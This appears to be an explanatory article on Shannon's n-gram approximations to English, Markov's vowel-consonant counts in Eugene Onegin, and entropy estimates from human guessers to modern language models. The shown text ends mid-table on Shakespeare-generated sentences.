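# Shannon's n-gram approximations to English and the limits of Markov models as explanations of language models

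## Markov chains, n-grams and next-word prediction

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. This describes both the large language models behind today's chatbots and much simpler programs that only count how often each word follows each other word in a collection of text. Both generate text by picking a next word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon used statistics of this kind to produce strings of words that pass for English over short stretches. If counting which word follows which can produce passable English, is a large language model more than a bigger version of a word-counting program?

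### Counting what comes next

A token is the unit a model predicts, which can be a letter, a word or a piece of a word. Shannon worked with letters and whole words, and large language models mostly work with pieces of words. The vocabulary is the set of tokens the model can choose from. A corpus is the body of text that supplies the statistics. The context is the preceding tokens that the model may use for its prediction.

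A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. P(food | chinese), for instance, stands for the probability that the next word is "food" given that the last one was "chinese". The plainest way to estimate it is to count how often "chinese food" occurs in the corpus and divide by the number of times "chinese" occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, do this for 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, an old dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. "Chinese" occurs 158 times, and 82 times "food" comes next, so the estimate is 82/158, or 0.52. Here are some of their counts:

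| Last word | Occurrences | "want" next | "to" next | "eat" next | "chinese" next | "food" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2,533 | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| want | 927 | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| to | 2,417 | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 |
| chinese | 158 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

This is part of a count table, which lists how often each token followed each context in a corpus. Dividing each row by the number of times its context occurs turns the counts into probabilities, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. "I want English food" comes to 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where 0.25 is the chance that a sentence opens with "I" and 0.68 is the chance that it ends after "food". The table reflects facts about grammar, such as that verbs usually follow "to", and facts about these speakers, who were asking an assistant for something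 and wanted Chinese food more often than English food.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model uses counts of n-grams to predict the next token from the previous n−1. The restaurant model is a 2-gram, or bigram, model, with one word of context. More context would help. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a reader expects "blue" or "clear", and "beautifully" alone is a much weaker clue. But people keep producing new sentences, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last few words. The assumption that this loses nothing important is called the Markov assumption, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. A model whose next-token probabilities depend only on the last k tokens is an order-k Markov model.

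The numbering causes confusion, because Shannon counted differently. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon numbered his imitations of English by the length of the n-gram, which includes the token the model is about to produce. The Markov order leaves that token out. An nth-order approximation in Shannon's sense is thus a Markov model of order n−1:

| Shannon's name | Statistics it needs | Markov order (tokens of context) |
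|---|---|---|
| First-order approximation | frequencies of single tokens | 0 |
| Second-order approximation | frequencies of pairs | 1 |
| Third-order approximation | frequencies of triples | 2 |
| nth-order approximation | frequencies of n-grams | n−1 |

Shannon also had a zero-order approximation, in which every token is equally likely, so it requires no frequency counts. Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, use the same conversion, so their "k-limited" source, with k tokens of context, generates a (k+1)-order approximation.

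In the strict mathematical sense, a Markov chain is a system that moves between states, with the next state depending only on the present one. A state can be a single token, a pair of tokens or a longer run. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) gives the example of a weather model in which each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy. To make tomorrow depend on yesterday as well as today, the model uses nine states, one for each two-day sequence. Similarly, an order-k model is an ordinary Markov chain whose states are runs of k tokens, though it needs many more states. The claim that a transformer, the design behind large language models, is itself a Markov chain relies on treating runs of tokens as states.

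### Shannon's three-letter language

Before turning to English, Shannon made up some tiny languages, and one of them is small enough to work through by hand. It has three letters, and each letter depends only on the one before it:

| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 |

Every probability here is a multiple of one tenth, so random digits from 0 to 9 are enough to generate text. After A, the digits 0 to 7 mean B, and 8 or 9 mean C. After B, 0 to 4 mean A, and 5 to 9 mean B. After C, 0 to 4 mean A, 5 to 8 mean B, and 9 means C. Suppose the text starts with A and the digits are 3, 7, 1, 9, 6, 2, 4, 0. The 3 gives B. The 7, read from the row for B, gives another B. The 1 gives A, the 9 gives C, and the remaining four digits give B, A, B, A. The result is ABBACBABA. Two As would never appear in a row, however long the text,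 because the table gives that pair a probability of zero.

The probabilities in the table determine how often each letter appears in the long run. The chance that the next letter is an A is one half after a B or a C, and zero after an A. The long-run share of As, a, is therefore half the share of the other letters, so a = (1 − a)/2, which gives a = 1/3. An A is followed by a C one time in five, a C is followed by another C one time in ten, and a B is never followed by a C. The share of Cs, c, therefore satisfies c = a/5 + c/10, which gives c = 2/27. The remaining 16/27 are Bs. These are the frequencies Shannon lists, with the share of As written as 9/27. In a 60-letter message, they predict about 20 As, 36 Bs and 4 Cs, and Shannon's printed sample of that length has 22, 35 and 3.

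The starting letter soon has little effect on the probabilities of later letters. If the first letter is A, the probability of an A at each following step is 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, and so on. These values alternate below and above 1/3, and their distance from it halves at each step. Some chains don't settle in this way. If a chain has separate parts with no transitions between them, the starting letter permanently affects which letters can appear. If a chain can return to a letter only after an even number of steps, the probabilities keep alternating. Shannon set such cases aside and assumed a source whose statistics are the same throughout any long text.

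### What Markov counted, and why

At the start of the twentieth century, it was a new idea that a chain of dependent events can settle to fixed frequencies. The law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli had proved for cases like coin tossing, holds that the average over many trials settles near a fixed value. All the early proofs assumed independent trials, in which no toss affects the next. In 1902 Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician with a theological training, asserted that the law requires independence. He argued that because crime figures and other social statistics obey the law, the individual acts behind them must be independent of one another, and therefore free.

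Markov, a professor in St Petersburg who called Nekrasov's work "an abuse of mathematics", attacked its mathematical premise. According to *The Life and Work of A. A. Markov*, by Basharin, Langville and Naumov, the quarrel led Markov to study chains. In a 1906 paper, he proved that the law of large numbers holds for certain sequences in which each term depends on the one before, starting with a two-state chain. One such counterexample is enough to refute Nekrasov's inference, regardless of one's view of free will.

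In 1913 Markov applied his theoretical result to a real sequence, the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse. He left out spaces, punctuation and the two Russian letters that only mark hardness or softness, sorted the rest into vowels and consonants, and counted by hand. There were 8,638 vowels, or 43.2%. The next letter was a vowel 12.8% of the time after a vowel and 66.3% of the time after a consonant. If neighbouring letters were independent, the two rates would be equal. Markov found 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, while independence would predict about 3,731, according to a calculation in *American Scientist*.

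The letters were clearly dependent, and Markov wanted to know how an average behaves despite that. Petruszewycz (1979) follows his calculation step by step in *A. A. Markov, ses probabilités en chaîne et les statistiques linguistiques*. Markov cut the text into 200 blocks of 100 letters and counted the vowels in each. The mean was about 43, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, was about 5.1. Independent letters would give a variance of about 24.5, and the observed variance is 0.208 times that. The counts varied so little because vowels and consonants tend to alternate. A vowel makes another vowel less likely, so long runs of either kind are rare and the blocks have similar counts. Markov then regrouped the same letters so that each new block of 100 took every fifth letter from a longer passage. Letters that far apart have little influence on each other, and the variance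 rose to about 28.9, not far from the figure for independent letters.

Markov's theory could also predict the ratio from the counts of pairs. A chain in which each letter depends only on the one before it gives 0.303. That is a good deal nearer to 0.208 than the value of 1 that independence implies, but it is still some way off. Markov therefore counted triplets as well, finding 115 runs of three vowels and 505 of three consonants. The other triplet counts follow by subtraction, and Miller and Chomsky set them all out:

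| Previous two letters | Vowel next | Consonant next | Share of vowels |
|---|---|---|---|
| vowel, vowel | 115 | 989 | 10.4% |
| consonant, vowel | 989 | 6,545 | 13.1% |
| vowel, consonant | 4,212 | 3,322 | 55.9% |
| consonant, consonant | 3,322 | 505 | 86.8% |

If one letter of context were enough, the last two rows would show the same share of vowels, since the latest letter is a consonant in both. The shares differ by 31 percentage points, with thousands of cases in each row. A chain with two letters of context predicts a ratio of 0.195, much closer to the observed 0.208. The result is not due to an error in Markov's hand count. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, recounted the same stanzas by computer in a modern-spelling edition and got 0.303 and 0.199 from the one-letter and two-letter models.

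So the study that first applied Markov chains to real data already showed that a first-order chain used too little context, even with a vocabulary of two symbols. Markov did not generate text from the counts, and Link notes in *Traces of the Mouth* that he did not comment on what they meant for language, because his aim was to check the theory. Shannon later used such statistics to generate new text.

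### From a table to a transformer

A transformer is the neural network design that today's large language models use. It takes a sequence of tokens, up to a fixed maximum length, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the list at one position takes in weighted amounts of the lists at earlier positions, with weights that depend on what those lists contain. By the top of the stack, the list at the last position can reflect anything in the context, and the program calculates the probabilities from it. These calculations use parameters, billions of them in a large model, which start out random. Training adjusts them gradually to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the corpus. The finished model calculates the probabilities from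 its parameters each time, rather than looking up the context in a table of counts. To write, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Developers usually train a chatbot further on examples and ratings of good answers, which changes the parameters but not this procedure.

A large language model generates text with the same loop that produced ABBACBABA, choosing one token at a time, by chance, based on what came before. Sharing this loop does not show that the model resembles a three-row table in any other respect. The two differ in how they get from the context to the probabilities. A plain count table has no row for a context that never occurred in the corpus, and it assigns zero probability to most continuations of the contexts it does have. In the restaurant data, for example, "to" never follows "i" and "food" never follows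 "to". A transformer gives a probability to every token after any context that fits into it, including a sentence that nobody has written before.

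## How Shannon made his samples of English

Shannon made his artificial English for a theory of telegraphs, telephones and television. The basic task in that field is to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. The equipment works the same way whatever a message means, so Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He focused instead on the fact that each message comes from a set of possible messages, because engineers can't know in advance which one people will send and have to build a system that can carry any of them.

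They can know which messages are likely, though, and save time by giving those the shortest signals. Telegraph code already did this, using a single dot for E and longer signals for Q, X and Z. Anniversary telegrams went further, encoding a whole stock greeting as a short string of numbers. To calculate how much time a good code could save, Shannon needed a mathematical description of a source of messages. He treated it as a stochastic process, which produces symbols one after another according to probabilities that may depend on the symbols already produced. By this definition, written English is a source, and so is the three-letter language that produced ABBACBABA. To show that such processes can come to resemble a real language, Shannon built a series of them, each using more of the statistics of English, and printed a sample from each.

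### The six samples

The letter samples use 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space.

| Sample | What the statistics of English fix | How the sample begins |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order letters | nothing beyond the alphabet | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| First-order letters | how common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Second-order letters | which letters follow each letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE |
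| Third-order letters | which letters follow each pair of letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| First-order words | how common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT OR |
| Second-order words | which words follow each word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN |

In the zero-order sample, each symbol is chosen independently with a probability of 1/27. J is as likely as E, and spaces are so rare that the "words" would average 26 letters in a long sample.

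In the first-order sample, E has a probability of 0.12 and W a probability of 0.02, but the order of the letters is still random. The most visible improvement is in the length of the words, because the space is the most common symbol in English text. Abramson (1963), in *The Structure of Language*, part of a textbook on information theory, gives its probability as 0.186, which implies an average of 4.4 letters between spaces. The 13 words in Shannon's sample average 4.6 letters. Since neighbouring symbols have no influence on each other, two spaces can also occur in a row, as they do four times in Abramson's own first-order sample.

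In the second-order sample, each letter depends on the one before, and much of the result is pronounceable. But T, S and D each appear as a whole word. Many English words begin with T and many end with it, so the process often puts a T after a space and a space after a T. With only one letter of context, it can't take into account that the T also began the word. The third-order sample uses two letters of context and contains no stray consonants, because English text hardly ever has a single T between two spaces. Eight of its 19 words are ordinary English words, compared with four of 22 in the second-order sample. Others, such as DEMONSTURES, are invented words that resemble English ones.

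Shannon then moved from letters to words, which he called "easier and better" than continuing with longer runs of letters. A third-order letter table needs a row for each of the 27², or 729, pairs of letters, and a fourth-order table needs 19,683 rows. Using whole words also makes all the spelling correct, which letter statistics could do only with contexts about as long as the words.

The first word sample, however, ignores context and draws words only according to how common they are, so short, frequent words often appear in a row, as in "THE A IN CAME THE TO OF TO". In the second-order sample, each word depends on the one before it, and most neighbouring words go together, but chance still determines what the sentence is about and whether it ever ends. Abramson thought this sample resembled the output of a "very excited and quite incoherent speaker".

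### Sampling from a book

For the first two samples Shannon used a book of random numbers, together with a table of letter frequencies for the second. He could have continued in this way, since tables of letter pairs, letter triples and word frequencies already existed. But he found a simpler method that needed no table:

1. Open a book at random, pick a letter on the page and write it down.
2. Turn to another page and read until that letter appears.
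3. Write down the letter that comes after it.
4. Search for this new letter on another page, and repeat.

Abramson did the same, starting with the letter U. The next U he found was followed by an R, the next R was followed by a T, and the sample eventually read URTESHETHING. For third-order text, the reader searches for the last two letters written. Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language* gives the example of a reader who has written IN, looks for those two letters in another book and finds a space after them. The reader then searches for an N followed by a space. For second-order words, the reader searches for the last word written.

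The method works because ordinary text contains each continuation in the right proportion. In the restaurant sentences, for instance, someone who opened the transcripts at random and read on to the next "chinese" would have about a 52% chance of copying down "food", the same probability that the count table gives. The reader has to turn to a new page each time because a search that started at the letter just copied would find that same letter, and the reader would copy out the book in order.

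The probabilities are only approximate, partly because one book is a small sample of English. Reading forward also favours occurrences of a letter that come after a long gap. In "see", for example, a reader who starts at a random point will nearly always meet the first E before the second. The method therefore produces an E after an E slightly too often. These errors are small and matter little for samples meant to give a "visual idea" of the series.

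Nothing in the procedure is specific to English, because all its information about the language comes from the text being searched. Abramson also applied it to French, German and Spanish, and to a language he left for the reader to identify. The third-order sample in that language includes NON SUM MINUS and is clearly Latin.

### Shannon's remarks on the samples

Shannon noticed that the samples make sense over about twice the range used to build them. The method for the second-order letter sample ensures only that pairs of letters are plausible, but he found that four-letter runs from the sample would usually fit into good sentences. For example, the sample's word ANTSOUTINYS contains eight overlapping four-letter runs, and six of them occur in familiar words: "ants", "outsource", "south", "outing", "routine" and "tiny". The other two, NTSO and INYS, are much harder to fit into a sentence.

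Shannon said that runs of four or more words from the second-order word sample fit easily into sentences, and he singled out the ten words "attack on an English writer that the character of this". They are the best stretch of a 35-word sample, and later runs such as "the time of who" and "told the problem for" are harder to fit. The rule describes these samples reasonably well, but it is unproven and sets a low standard, because a run of words can fit into some sentence without being at all likely in English.

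Shannon concluded from the samples' growing resemblance to English that "a sufficiently complex stochastic process will give a satisfactory representation" of a source. This claim goes well beyond the evidence of the samples, since the most elaborate one used only one word of context. How plausible it is also depends on what the representation is for. None of the six samples is satisfactory to read, but a code designer only needs the process to give sequences of symbols roughly the right probabilities. The code will then save time even if the process never produces a sensible paragraph. Shannon went on to use such probabilities to define entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol.

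The conclusion is about sources, and Shannon did not say that people produce language this way. His method depended on books whose writers had chosen their words for other reasons. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky accepted a process with a fixed number of tokens of context as a convenient summary of the statistics of messages, but rejected it as a "serious proposal" about how people create and interpret what they say. Chomsky also argued that no such process could serve as a grammar of English.

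Shannon would have liked to see further approximations, but wrote that the labor "becomes enormous at the next stage". A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a word occurs once in 2,000 words of text, and one particular word follows it one time in 50. The pair then occurs once in 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Someone making a third-order word sample from a book would have to search that much text to add one word after that pair.

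Computers later made letter samples much easier to produce. In 1971, Hirata and Bryden used published counts to generate 10,000 letters at each order from zero to four for *Tables of letter sequences varying in order of approximation to English*. Their program chose each next letter at random, weighted by its count. They left some of the output, such as AVOICECAME, out of their tables because it was so close to English. At the third and fourth orders, the program sometimes reached a context for which every possible next letter had a count of zero, and it had to start a new string.

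### People in place of a book

Two years after Shannon's paper, George Miller, later Chomsky's co-author, and Jennifer Selfridge went beyond second-order words by having people supply each next word, which avoided searching books or counting anything. *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material* (1950) describes their method. For a second-order list, they gave someone a common word such as "he" or "the" and asked for a sentence containing it. They noted the word that came directly after it, gave that word to another person who had not heard the first sentence, and repeated this. For higher orders, they gave each person a run of several words to use in a sentence. They then added the word that came after the run, dropped the run's first word, and showed the new run to someone else.

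A third-order list made in this way begins "family was large dark animal came roaring down the middle of my friends". Each person saw two words and added a third, so every run of three words comes from one person's sentence. One person could continue "middle of" with "my", and the next, who could not see "middle", could continue "of my" with "friends". A fifth-order list, in which each person saw four words, begins "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms where they have". This text is coherent over longer stretches, but its subject still drifts.

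The participants drew on their own knowledge of English and whatever was on their minds to make these lists, which mention a dormitory, Harvard Square and "my date". The lists are not quite samples from an n-gram model, because the probabilities didn't come from a corpus. People can also misjudge frequency. Hirata and Bryden cite evidence that college students misjudge how common even single letters are. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people's knowledge of English more directly, by asking them to guess the letters of a text.

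Miller and Selfridge wanted to know how much context makes a string of words easy to remember. They made lists of the second, third, fourth, fifth and seventh orders. For the first order they scrambled words from these lists, and for the zero order they drew at random from the 30,000 most common English words. They took ordinary text from fiction and biography. They made two sets of 32 lists, each set containing all eight kinds in lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 50 words. Twenty people, mostly students at Harvard and Radcliffe, took part, ten for each set. They heard a recording of each list read in a near monotone, waited for a bell and wrote down what they remembered. The score was the percentage of words recalled, in any order.

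Recall rose with the order of approximation and fell with the length of the list. For 10-word lists, recall improved little beyond the second order. Participants recalled 20-word lists of the third order as well as ordinary text, but at 50 words only the fifth and seventh orders came close to it. The following year, in the textbook *Language and Communication*, Miller (1951) called fourth-order text "rememberable nonsense".

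One weakness of the design is that, at each length, participants heard the lists in order from least to most context, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But other experimenters found the same general pattern. A later experiment by Deese, reported by Howe (1966), in *Studies of Recall and Storage in Short-Term Memory*, gives these averages for 50-word lists:

| Order of approximation | Words recalled out of 50 |
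|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 26.7 |
| 6 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 23.8 |

Recall improves by about ten words between order 0 and order 2, but by only six more between order 2 and order 8. The dip after order 5 may have occurred because some lists happened to be easier than others. Miller and Selfridge attributed most of the irregularity in their own results to peculiarities of individual lists.

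They concluded that meaningful text is easy to learn because it preserves familiar short-range associations between words, and that nonsense which preserves them is also easy to learn. Unlike Shannon's claim, theirs is about people, but it concerns how people remember text rather than how they produce speech. They wrote that a speaker's choice of words also depends on "his needs and intentions", the situation and the audience, but set those influences aside.

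Miller and Selfridge's emphasis on short-range associations came partly from their scoring, which gave credit for single words in any order. Howe describes experiments that gave credit for longer correct sequences, and in these the higher orders had a larger advantage. Coleman, one of the experimenters, had expected high-order lists to do substantially worse than prose, because the method ignores punctuation and the lists become ungrammatical, but they did not when long sequences were scored. Coleman's explanation was that the method puts words in more familiar orders than ordinary prose does. Howe concluded that Miller and Selfridge were wrong to treat only short-range associations as important, though nearby words seem to have more influence than distant ones.

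## How longer context improves prediction and fluency

Shannon's samples look more like English as the context grows, but how closely they resemble it is a matter of judgement. The drop in entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, measures how much each extra letter or word of context helps prediction.

### Entropy and perplexity

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8 and none for a certainty. Entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

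H = −Σ p log₂ p

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race between eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to win, the entropy is 3 bits. If their chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, it is 2 bits. In the second case, a clerk who telegraphs the winner in binary can use the single digit 0 for the favourite and six digits for each of the four outsiders, and will send an average of two digits per race. This is the lowest average any code can achieve, because the average cannot be less than the entropy.

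Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. The uneven race has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as a race between four equally good horses.

Researchers score a language model on text that wasn't used to build it. They take the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next, and average log₂(1/p) over the text. They call this average the cross-entropy, or code length. A code based on wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary, so over a long text the code length can't fall below the true entropy of the source. Every model therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of English, and better models give tighter ones.

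Jurafsky and Martin built three models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million:

| Words of context | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 962 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 170 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 109 | 6.8 |

The first word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word by 2.5 bits, and the second reduces it by only another 0.6. The size of the corpus probably explains part of that difference, since many three-word sequences appear only once or never in its 38 million words.

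### Shannon's N-gram entropy

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon defined F_N as the average uncertainty about the next letter when the previous N−1 letters are known. His three-letter language, the source of ABBACBABA, gives a simple example. If all three letters were equally likely, the uncertainty would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Their actual frequencies reduce it to 1.25 bits, which is F₁. Once the previous letter is known, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits after an A, 1 bit after a B and 1.36 bits after a C. Weighted by how often each letter occurs, these average 0.93 bits, which is F₂. F₃ and all later values are also 0.93, because in this language the next letter depends only on the one before it. For any order-k Markov source, F_N likewise falls until the context is k tokens long and then stays flat.

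The average uncertainty about the next letter never rises as N grows, although a particular context can increase it. A reader who has just seen a C is less sure of the next letter (1.36 bits) than one who has seen nothing (1.25 bits). The average cannot rise because the probabilities after a short context are a blend of the probabilities after the longer contexts that end in it. In English, what follows H is a blend of what follows TH, SH, CH and so on. Blending evens out the probabilities or leaves them unchanged, so the uncertainty after a short context is at least as great as the average uncertainty after the longer ones. This holds for the true probabilities of the language, but predictions from a table estimated from a limited corpus can get worse with more context.

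Shannon calculated the first few values for English with 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The last column converts them to perplexities:

| Statistics used | Bits per letter | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| none (F₀) | 4.76 | 27 |
| single letters (F₁) | 4.03 | 16 |
| pairs (F₂) | 3.32 | 10 |
| triples (F₃) | 3.1 | 9 |
| whole words | 2.14 | 4 |

The first four rows match the statistics behind Shannon's four samples of letters from 1948, and the last row matches the first-order word sample. F₃ is approximate because the published table of triples left out those that run from one word into the next. For the last row, Shannon assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n, stopping at rank 8,727, where the probabilities add up to one. This gives 11.82 bits per word, which he divided among its letters and the space. Nobody had published tables for runs of four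 letters or more, so he could not use letter counts to go beyond F₃.

### The guessing game

Shannon used English speakers' knowledge of the language's statistics instead of counting. He asked someone to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after every mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable. In "small oblong", for instance, the person missed the S and M of "small" and the O, B and L of "oblong", but guessed the rest correctly.

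In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five. The R at the start of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the E, R and S after the V took one each.

The list of numbers carries the same information as the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. If the number for a letter is 15, the twin's fifteenth guess is the right one, so the twin can reconstruct the whole passage from the numbers alone. Shannon then replaced the twin with written lists. In principle, the guesser could write down an ordered list of guesses for every possible run of preceding letters, and anyone with a copy of the lists could turn the text into numbers and back.

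Most of the guess numbers are 1s, so they are easy to compress, and their frequencies put limits on the entropy of the text. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%. If every context leaves the same 80-to-20 odds, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. If 60% of contexts leave no doubt and the other 40% leave two equally likely letters, the average uncertainty is 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same guess-number frequencies. Shannon's upper and lower bounds generalize these two cases.

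For his main experiment he took 100 passages of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and ran a similar test with about a hundred letters known. The guesser could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. These are some of the results:

| Letters known | Right on first guess (of 100) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
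| 5 | 58 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 62 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| about 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With a hundred letters of context, English has an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon rounded this to about one bit, which would make roughly three quarters of printed English redundant.

The samples are small. The drop from 58 to 48 between five and six known letters has to be chance, since the true uncertainty can't rise with more context, and a swing of that size is common in 100 trials. The rise from 60 to 80 at the longest context is harder to attribute to chance. Shannon also used a person as the predictor, and a person won't always guess letters in order of their true probability. The upper bound holds even for a bad guesser, but he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal one, though rough calculations persuaded him that it was safe anyway.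 The figures also come from a single book, and Shannon noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry usually gave somewhat poorer scores.

### From guessers to language models

The number of guesses doesn't show how sure the guesser was, which is why the two bounds are so far apart. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, so that their stakes showed how probable they thought each letter was. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the resulting upper bound as 1.25 bits per character, on the same text that Shannon used.

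In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) used a model instead of human guessers. They built a word trigram model, which uses two words of context, from 583 million words of news, legal records, encyclopedias and office mail. On the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 American documents, it needed 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.46 for a code that used only the frequency of each character. The result is not quite comparable with Shannon's figures, because the model had to predict 95 symbols, including capitals, digits and punctuation. Still, it falls between his bounds of 1.3 and 2.2 bits for ten known letters, about the length of two short words. Brown and colleagues called the trigram idea "almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores meaning and most of grammar, and they expected better models to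 beat it.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model from Meta, on 925 short stories from the web forum Reddit. The average code length was 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's rounded figure from 1951.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models on web text, varying the context far beyond a hundred characters. At 100 characters, the code lengths lay within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, although Shannon had thought the curve was levelling off around 100. Encyclopedia articles gave a similar curve, while poems were harder to predict and their curve seemed to level off. Scheibner and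 colleagues put any floor below half a bit per character for at least some kinds of text.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurement to books and scientific documents of up to 131,008 tokens, about the length of a novel, using four larger models and 500 documents of each kind. The code length fell with each of twelve doublings of the context. According to their fitted curves, each doubling produced a gain about a fifth smaller than the one before. Gains that shrink at that rate add up to a finite total, so the results are compatible with a floor above zero, though the measurements have not yet reached one.

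An order-k Markov source would have a flat curve beyond k tokens. If these measurements reflect English itself, no Markov model of modest order can describe it exactly, although one may still be a useful approximation.

Code lengths are only upper bounds on the entropy, so a model's curve could fall simply because the model was trained on long documents and is bad at using short contexts. The four models of Scheibner and colleagues do disagree with one another below 100 characters, though three of them agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000. Scheibner and colleagues also ran a check that needs no language model, counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart in the web text and measuring how much one helps to predict the other. The effect is tiny but detectable thousands of characters away, and it fades slowly, remaining about three quarters as strong at ten times the distance. In Shannon's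 three-letter language, by contrast, the influence of the first letter halves with every step.

Distant text seems to help prediction through its arrangement as well as its vocabulary, which may reveal what a document is about. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled them, leaving the chunk next to the prediction in place. The same words were still available, but they helped less, especially when the chunks were smallest. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models were trained on text in its normal order. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect a slow decline, because text from randomly chosen grammars that build sentences as branching trees shows a similar one, given some further assumptions.

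Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, a rising share of tokens becomes almost certain, which accounts for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. A name that appeared several pages earlier is plausibly one such token. Memorisation could have the same effect, because a longer context makes it easier for a model to identify a document from its training data and recall the rest. To allow for this, the researchers included dated BBC news articles so that they could use text published after a model's training. Uncertainty fell with longer context across their corpora, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

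### Fluency, and where it comes from

Better prediction should also make for better output, and it does. In 2015 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, counted letter sequences in the works of Shakespeare, about 4.6 million characters, and generated text with increasing amounts of context:

| Letters of context | From the output |
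|---|---|
| 2 | Fare sid on Che as al my he sheace ing. |
| 4 | Great though I gain; for talk to mine and to the Christ |
| 7 | Hath he call you I bear; the admiration; but young. |
| 10 | Nay, then, that was hers, It speaks against your other service |

The count tables show why four letters of context already work so well. In this corpus, "Firs" is always followed by "t", and "ello" is followed by "w" 82% of the time, as in "fellow". But after "rst" and a space, 43 different characters are possible. A few letters of context are enough to finish a word but provide little information about the next one. Shannon's guessers also made most of their mistakes at the beginning of words.

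Goldberg thought the longer-context samples were as good as the imitation Shakespeare that a small neural network had recently produced. He was more impressed by the network's imitation of computer code, which closed its brackets and kept its indentation. The output of his own tables, built from Linux source code, was "pretty much junk" with ten letters of context. With twenty it was quite good, but he noted that the tables still could not keep track of brackets, because the opening bracket may lie far outside the context. Lufkin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In prose, each doubling of the context helps less than the one before, whereas in code the benefit stays about level until the context reaches roughly 1,000 characters.

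Some of the fluency of the later samples comes from copying the source text. Goldberg's ten-letter output includes the line "Hath been balm to heal their woes". In *Henry VI, Part 3*, the king says "My pity hath been balm to heal their wounds". The process followed Shakespeare's line as far as "wo" and could depart from it there only because the ten characters "l their wo" occur somewhere else in the plays with an "e" after them.

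The same thing happens with words. Jurafsky and Martin generated sentences from Shakespeare's 884,647 words:

| Words of context | From the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hill he late speaks; or! a more to leg less first you enter |
| 1 | What means, sir. I confess she? |
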